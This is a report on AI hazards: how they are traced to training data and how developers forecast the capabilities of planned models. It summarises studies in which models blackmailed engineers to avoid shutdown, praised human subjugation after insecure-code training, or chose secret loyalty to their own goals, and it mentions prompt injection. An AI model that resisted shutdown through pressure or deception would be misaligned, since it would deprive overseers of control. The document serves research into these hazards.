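### Predicted hazards and accidental ones

Researchers discovered an effect of this kind by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful advice and praised the subjugation of humans in conversations unrelated to code. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a set of questions the researchers had selected. The effect disappeared when they kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user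 asked for insecure code for a class. The flawed code therefore could not have been the whole cause.

Other hazards have a longer written history. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to help attackers find software flaws. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra described models that learn to please the people who rate them. Shevlane and colleagues listed help with biological weapons as a dangerous capability in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023).

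The table compares seven hazards. For capabilities that grow gradually, the observation date is when OpenAI first rated a model High. For the others, it is the date of an early, well-known report of the hazard in a language model, though someone may have seen a weaker form before then.

| Hazard | Described | Observed | Traced to | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 1960 | 2020, in a model that summarized text | A score that only approximates what the developer wants | Predicted |
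| Blackmail to avoid shutdown | 2008, as resistance to shutdown | May 2025 | Gaps in safety training and expectations about AI from pretraining | Predicted, but from another cause |
| Cyberattack skill | 2018 | February 2026 | General coding skill, plus dedicated training in some models | Predicted |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 2021 | 2022 | Partly to human ratings that favour agreement | Predicted |
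| Biological weapons knowledge | By 2023 | July 2025 | Partly to specialist documents in the training data | Predicted |
| Prompt injection (commands hidden in text the model reads) | 2022 | 2022 | Commands and data reaching the model as one stream of text | Found by users |
| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | February 2025 | A learned link between one kind of bad act and bad character in general | Found by accident |

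Five of the seven hazards in the table were predicted, but this does not measure how well people predict hazards, because the table leaves out hazards that nobody has found and predictions that have not come true.

The early descriptions also differ in how much they would have helped a designer. Wiener's warning covers reward hacking, but no one could have used it to find which test was faulty. Even a correct prediction can point a designer to the wrong source. Omohundro reasoned that a system would work out that it can't achieve its goal once it is off. A designer who accepted that argument would have worked on the model's goals, but Anthropic later attributed the blackmail to stories in the training data and missing safety training.

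Prompt injection looks avoidable in hindsight. Security engineers had known since the late 1990s that a database can run text typed into a form as a command. The fault in language models is similar enough that somebody could have looked for it. Similarly, most of the runaway reactions in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's study involved chemistry that was already documented.

### Training models with and without an ingredient

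The most direct way to trace a hazard is to train two models that differ in one respect and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) to find out whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The other two had ordinary data plus a small share, about 1%, of machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's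 documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles and similar material. No documents covered the second set, drawn from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

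| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary web text about AI contributes to misaligned choices. Adding more bad examples had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. Random choice would score 50%, so the models in the first and third rows had little tendency toward either action. Adding good examples produced a strong tendency to choose the aligned action, even in situations that no added document had described.

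The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stories about evil machines from the effect of other writing about AI. The error bars cover eight prompt wordings but do not show how much two identical training runs would differ. Picking one of two written options is also very different from behaving well during hours of work with real tools.

After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model that had read extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, though they also found that some ways of adding bad examples led to a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

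Adding good examples reduced misbehaviour traced to text about AI more than deleting that text did, so a designer should not assume that deletion is the best response. Adding the examples only in the last 10% of training before post-training gave most of the benefit. This hazard can therefore be reduced quite late, after the design freeze.

Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or about $40,000 at the roughly $2 per chip-hour implied by the costs of Olmo 3. A well-funded laboratory can test many ingredients at this scale, but it cannot retrain a leading system every time it suspects one of causing a hazard. For large models, developers mostly have to add something late in training and see whether the behaviour changes.

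### Tracing blackmail in a large model

Anthropic's investigation of blackmail worked this way. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, reported that Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail in a fictional test in which engineers seemed to be planning to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

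- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from some other part of training, such as the tasks that build capabilities.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test the model worked as an agent with tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped the character "Claude" more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

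The researchers then trained a model further on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but training on a large, well-made set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. If reinforcement learning had been causing the behaviour, it should have brought the blackmail back.

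Anthropic went further in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support this only indirectly. Anthropic showed that stories about good AI reduce blackmail, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and the company did not report training a Claude model without the stories about evil AI. Tice and colleagues came closer to that test by training a model on filtered text, though the model was much smaller and they tested it with multiple-choice questions. Together the two studies make a good case that text about AI contributes to the problem, but they don't show how much it contributes in a large model.

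Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on scenarios that resembled the test. This suppressed blackmail but did not reduce misalignment in their broader automated checks. Such training may remove the warning sign while leaving most of the hazard in place, which is a practical reason to trace a behaviour to its source before correcting it.

Adding documents has also helped trace emergent misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made the model behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. So the source was partly the model's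 learned association between cheating and being bad, which an engineer would not find by inspecting the grader.

### Estimating the influence of single documents

Researchers cannot train a separate model for every document, so they estimate which documents contributed to a particular output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys several approaches. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word, so it would miss a document that taught the model the same idea in different words. Other methods train models on different subsets of the data and use statistics to estimate which documents contributed.

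A third approach uses gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how a small increase in that parameter would change the model's error on a given text. Training on a document moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on it. If the same movement also makes some answer more likely, the document has contributed to that answer. A method called TracIn adds up this effect over saved stages of training:

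influence of document on answer ≈ sum over stages of [step size × (document's gradient · answer's gradient)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with only two parameters, for example, a document might have gradient (2, 1) and an answer might have gradient (3, −1). The product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on the document should lower the error on the answer by about 0.05, making the answer more likely. For a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon, each list would have about 375 billion entries, and there are billions of documents, so researchers compress the gradients or compare only some of the documents.

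In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to study an answer in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the answer but were otherwise mostly irrelevant. In one with 52 billion, they had themes such as the survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. This hinted at the explanation Anthropic later gave for blackmail. It also suggests that searching for shared words becomes less useful as models grow.

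Influence estimates are better at identifying training data that might have caused a hazard than at proving that it did. They rest on approximations and can mislead when many documents contain the same information. Removing one of a thousand similar articles may change nothing, even though removing all of them would change a great deal. The estimates also require a trained model, so a developer can use them only to choose data for the next one.

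### Facts that no document contains

Sometimes no single training document states what a model has learned. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements giving the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a number. Three or more such distances are normally enough to locate the place. No statement identified it as Paris, but the trained model could name the city and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write its definition.

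The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated patterns. The models also had a lot of help, because they were trained on many examples about one hidden fact and had already learned about Paris, so they only had to identify it. A model never trained on text about a dangerous laboratory technique would have the harder task of constructing that knowledge from hints scattered among trillions of unrelated pretraining tokens. The study shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact may not stop a model from learning it, but it doesn't show that a model could rebuild an entire subject.

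Later work extended the finding from facts to behaviour. In January 2025 Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using data that never contained a word like "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In December 2025 another group that included Betley trained a model on 90 biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler. Each detail was harmless and none identified him on its own, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who checked the details one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them, because the danger lay in the combination.

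### Specialized knowledge and general skill

Tracing a hazard to its source is most useful to a designer when the hazard depends on material that the model doesn't otherwise need. Detailed knowledge of biological weapons comes partly from specialist documents, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data, as in the filtering experiments discussed later. But much of a model's skill at cyberattacks comes from abilities that developers are trying to improve.

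The research group Epoch AI divides that skill into finding a weakness in a program and developing an exploit, a way of using the weakness to make the program do something unauthorized. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and they attribute the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing flaws.

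Anthropic then experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Opus 4.7, according to ITPro. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the company chose not to train Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks as it became more capable overall. It came close to the stronger Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at exploiting them.

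That gap doesn't establish that finding flaws comes with general coding skill while exploiting them requires dedicated training. Mythos Preview is evidence against this explanation, since it developed exploits without being explicitly trained to. Mythos 5 may simply be a more capable model than Opus 5. The two are not a matched pair, and Anthropic has not published a comparison of models that differ only in their cyber training. Even a model trained without cyber tasks may still have learned about security from its pretraining text.

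OpenAI's statements broadly support the same conclusion, although the company also trained for the skill. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) attributes jumps in its models' cybersecurity skill to their general progress. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the first model that OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The model was also a better programmer, so it's impossible to tell from the rating how much the dedicated training added. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to discover unknown flaws and develop exploits, and released it in August 2026 to vetted users only.

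A developer can remove one source of the hazard by not building a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber. The larger source appears to be programming skill, which the developer wants to keep.

Biology may be moving in the same direction. Anthropic expects the most substantial biological risks to come from models that can carry out long research tasks on their own, and Opus 5 still has important limitations at such tasks. The hazard list should therefore have separate entries for knowledge of particular pathogens and the ability to run a research project. A developer can look for the documents that supply the knowledge, but the research ability is likely to improve along with the model's general ability to plan, check its work and correct mistakes.

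## Forecasting what a planned model will be able to do

Much of the skill behind cyberattacks and independent research seems to grow with a model's general ability. At the design freeze, a developer therefore needs to estimate how capable the planned model will be. Developers can calculate fairly well in advance how accurately a model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will complete. They need the forecast of tasks to judge whether a hazard on their list will become real.

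### The scaling law for loss

In pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how wrong these predictions are on average. For a single token, the loss is −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.

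A scaling law is a formula for predicting the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones. The most common form is

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Developers train many small models of different sizes, find the values of E, A, a, B and b that best fit the results, and then put in the planned model's N and D.

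Hoffmann and colleagues, who popularized this form in 2022, estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.029. Either change doubles the computation, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Later researchers disputed the exact constants, but under any formula of this kind, each further doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

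The constants are easy to get wrong. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the 2020 result trained their models on too little data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) investigated why small models had been such poor guides to larger ones. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of up to 134 million, and tested it at 268 million.

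The result depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no law in the results. They found an imprecise law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is practical because a model that small trains in under an hour on one chip.

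This helps developers who want to compare designs cheaply, but the largest model in the test was only about eight times the size of the largest one used to fit the law. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 1,400 times as many parameters as that test model, or about 86 times as many counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. They recommend using small experiments to learn how a design behaves as it grows, for example when deciding where to put the layers that keep the network's internal values in a stable range.

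They also kept the data fixed and changed only the model, and they expect research on data to need different techniques. A developer who leaves out documents about a hazard changes the data, so the constants fitted on the old data may no longer apply.

### From loss to success on a task

Nobody is harmed by a low loss. To forecast a capability, a developer needs a second curve that links loss to success on a task. Researchers often use an S-shaped curve such as

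success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (loss − m)))

where m is the loss at which the model succeeds half the time and k sets how steep the curve is. With made-up values of k = 50 and m = 0.80, the curve gives:

| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06% |
| 0.90 | 0.7% |
| 0.85 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 92% |

In the steep part of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted success rate. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.82 and the model reaches 0.78, the success rate will be 73% instead of the predicted 27%. In the flat part, the developer may have no successes from which to estimate k or m. Suppose a developer has two models, with losses of 0.95 and 0.90, and gives each of them 50 attempts at the task. Both will probably fail every time, and the developer then can't tell whether the next model will master the task or whether no model will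 for years.

Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a smooth curve. In an earlier study that Lourie and colleagues cite, performance improved reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. On others, larger models improved suddenly, got worse, or got worse before they got better. Lourie and colleagues also cite a more encouraging 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if their architectures differ, as long as they trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two architectures, but not to compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on everything.

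Training after pretraining also changes how capable a model is at a given loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

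In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this shift for reasoning models with published weights. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, newer ones scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a given loss, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a developer who forecasts from loss alone will miss about half the progress.

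### Why long tasks can seem to become possible suddenly

Dangerous tasks usually have many steps. If a model completes each step with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability r^n. For a task of 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Suppose a model must get 100 steps right to complete a task. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right, a tester who runs the task 100 times will more likely than not see it fail every time. At 99%, the tester will see about 37 successes. The model has improved by only four percentage points at each step, but on the test it seems to have gained a new ability.

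Real agents don't fit this formula exactly. A model that notices and repairs half of its mistakes effectively fails half as often, which would raise the success rate at 95% reliability from 0.6% to 8%. Software that lets the model check its work or try again therefore changes the forecast. Mistakes can also cluster, as when a model misunderstands the goal and wastes every later step.

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether capabilities really emerge suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of how the tests are scored. If a test gives a point for a five-digit answer only when every digit is right, a model that gets 60% of digits right will score 8%, and one that gets 90% right will score 59%. With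 credit for each digit, the same improvement looks gradual.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that other researchers checked this explanation and found that some sharp jumps persist under continuous scores. The review also describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 small models through training. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson's team measured this ability by how much it reduced loss, and the reduction grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Loss is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. However, the jump occurred during the training of individual models, while Wei's team had compared models of different sizes.

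Both sides are probably right about some tasks. A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring still matters, since an attacker also needs the whole attack to work. But the cause of a jump affects whether a developer can forecast it. If the model improves gradually at each step, the developer can measure its reliability on each step and forecast the whole task before any model completes it. If the model acquires a new internal mechanism, there may be no partial progress to measure.

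Even in the gradual case, the forecast is rough. A developer who expects 98% reliability on each step, give or take one point, should expect the model to complete a 100-step task between 5% and 37% of the time. The developer also has to know what the steps are, which is harder for a new kind of attack than for an old one.

### Forecasts tested in experiments

In 2024 Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability before any model in their sample showed it. They further trained models that did no better than chance on a test, using examples of the task. This brought out the ability in smaller models than usual, and the more examples they used, the smaller the model could be. They used this shift to estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability without the extra training. They tried the method on four standard tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common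 sense and grammar. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability.

A forecast that extends only to models trained with four times more compute gives little warning, because better methods alone could make up that difference in about a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. To apply the technique to a dangerous capability, a developer would also have to collect examples of the harmful task and train models to do it, which would create some of the hazard being forecast.

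*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports more precise results for a much simpler ability, continuing a repeated pattern. A small mechanism called an induction head lets a model do this. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text, the model predicts "B" the next time "A" appears. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, forms first, and Howe used it as a warning sign that an induction head would follow.

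Howe trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for their random starting values, on an invented language. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe derived a rule from these runs that induction will follow 975 steps, give or take 150, after the earlier mechanism passes a set strength. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn induction, 10 because the language had no repetition and 5 because the model had only one layer. None of them triggered the first rule.

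Howe then published the rule before training any new models, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results. All 10 forecasts for wider models, for which repetition was also rarer, were correct to within the stated range. So were 9 of the 10 forecasts for models trained on a different invented language. Six models in these tests could not learn induction, and the rule did not predict that any of them would.

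The rule failed when Howe tried to break it. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful on its own, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn induction. Howe fixed this by requiring a second sign. The 975-step gap also depended on the training settings, and halving the size of the training steps made it 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule worked better, because the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the event. This rule got all five forecasts right in its own blind test.

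A developer would find such a method hard to use at the design freeze because the warning comes only later, during training, and because Howe knew beforehand which mechanism comes first. Researchers know of no comparable early mechanism for planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen, and such abilities may depend on many mechanisms at once. The experiment shows that a sudden change can be predictable when people understand its cause, but they do not yet understand what causes the dangerous capabilities on a developer's list.

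### Forecasting harm instead of test scores

A high test score is still not the same as help to a criminal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring that help with an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI model / performance of people without it

People in the second group can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. If 10% of them complete a task, and 50% of those with the model do, then U is 5. When nobody can do the task without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The underlying rates also matter, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5 too.

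Such studies take months, and nobody can run one on a model that doesn't exist. The same paper therefore proposes a shortcut. Researchers would collect the uplift ratios of older models and fit a formula that predicts them from public benchmark scores:

U ≈ β1 × (score on benchmark 1) + β2 × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is a weight estimated from past studies. The proposal is for minor new versions of a model, whose benchmark scores are cheap to obtain. Researchers would repeat the human trials when the predicted uplift is high.

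At the design freeze, a developer would have to forecast the benchmark scores before using the formula, so errors in the forecasts would add to the formula's own error. Few good studies are available for estimating the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues say that existing studies have too few participants, lack control groups or use methods that can't be compared. For ethical reasons, participants also work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. The suggested standard is that a substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which would leave up to three quarters unexplained. For now this is a research plan, and a developer couldn't base a design decision on it.

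Rare failures need another method because ordinary testing may never find them. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably miss this failure, but ten billion prompts from real users will produce it about a hundred times.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Testers give each prompt a risk score for how close the model came to failing, so even a test without failures provides information. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores:

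log(share of prompts that score above t) ≈ a × t + b

If one prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the line implies that one in a million will score above 6. The testers can then check whether a score of 6 would count as a failure.

The method works only if the rarest prompts continue the pattern of the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Such errors can arise when users send a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set.

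Their solution was to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. This is unusual because it changes the model to suit the test. A developer could plan this training at the freeze, but would need a trained model to carry it out and to make the forecast.

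### How well forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd, AI researchers, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
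| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

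Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. These five failures are not independent, because they all cover the same period and a single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged gains at low scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points will expect 10% after three more steps, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. A developer can make the same mistake with a dangerous capability, because a score of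 4% hardly looks urgent.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for AI research tasks and fairly close for using a computer and fixing software. But the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench was the benchmark in the group most directly linked to a dangerous capability, though one miss doesn't prove that hacking is especially hard to forecast.

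Forecasters can also overestimate how well models will do real work when they extrapolate from benchmarks. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of that measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than test tasks. A developer could therefore underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still overestimate how much a model with those scores would help an attacker, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

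### When the loss trend broke

Until 2026, the leading models' loss seemed the safest quantity to extrapolate. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76.

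In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The new rate is uncertain because only some of the 13 models were released after February 2026. Because the sample is code, the loss may be a better guide to hacking skill than to knowledge of biology.

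Suppose a developer had frozen a design in February 2026 and used the old trend to forecast the loss of the best models in November. The developer would have expected a drop of about 0.017, but at the new rate the drop was about 0.117. The error of 0.10 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the made-up success curve above, a difference of 0.10 can separate a model that succeeds 8% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time.

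The break doesn't refute the scaling law, which predicts loss for a given model size, amount of data and training method. A trend over time also depends on how quickly a company increases its spending and improves its methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The post presents this as a default hypothesis that other explanations should have to improve on.

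If it is right, OpenAI's own engineers could have predicted the drop, because they knew what they had changed and could have tested the changes on small models before starting the large run. An outsider extending a line through past releases could not have predicted it. A developer should therefore calculate its next model's loss from the planned design instead of extrapolating from past releases.

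The break also makes the second curve, which links loss to success, less reliable. The developer estimated that curve from earlier models, and a model with a much lower loss than any of them falls outside that data. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the developer would not know how many steps of an attack the model could complete.

Capabilities also did not speed up in step with the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about this mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend but two indices of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Capabilities had sped up earlier, when the loss was still falling slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster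 progress on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. A developer who watched only the loss would have missed that earlier acceleration, and in 2026 might have expected capabilities to grow seven times faster.

After the rate of progress changes, a developer can make one forecast with the old rate and another with the new one, and plan for the hazards that appear in either. Averaging the two would repeat the mistake that made many of Todd's forecasts too low. During the training run, the developer can compare the actual loss with the forecast at every checkpoint. If the loss falls below the expected range, the developer can pause and test the model before deciding whether to change the remaining data.

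## Allowing for capabilities found only after training

A forecast made at the design freeze describes the model as its developer expects to test it. After training ends, people keep finding better ways to use the model, and some of these methods bring out abilities that nobody had measured. The developer therefore has to allow for a gap between what tests show and what the model can eventually do.

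### How a finished model gains abilities

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find a serious flaw in a large program. The tester pastes in the code, asks once, and the model answers that the code looks fine. Several later changes could turn this failure into a success:

1. Someone words the request better, for example by asking the model to examine one function at a time. This brings out knowledge the model already had.
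2. Someone gives the model tools. It can then run the program to check a suspicion, or look up documentation.
3. Someone pays for more computation per answer, as longer reasoning or as repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). This helps only if something can pick out the successful attempt, as running the code often can.
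4. Someone trains the model further on similar problems.
5. Someone divides the program among many agents, which check each other's findings.

Only further training changes the model's weights, so customers can make the other four changes as well as the developer can.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Such improvements are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on one scale. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without it. It takes four steps to calculate:

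1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to match that performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the gain from tool use was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

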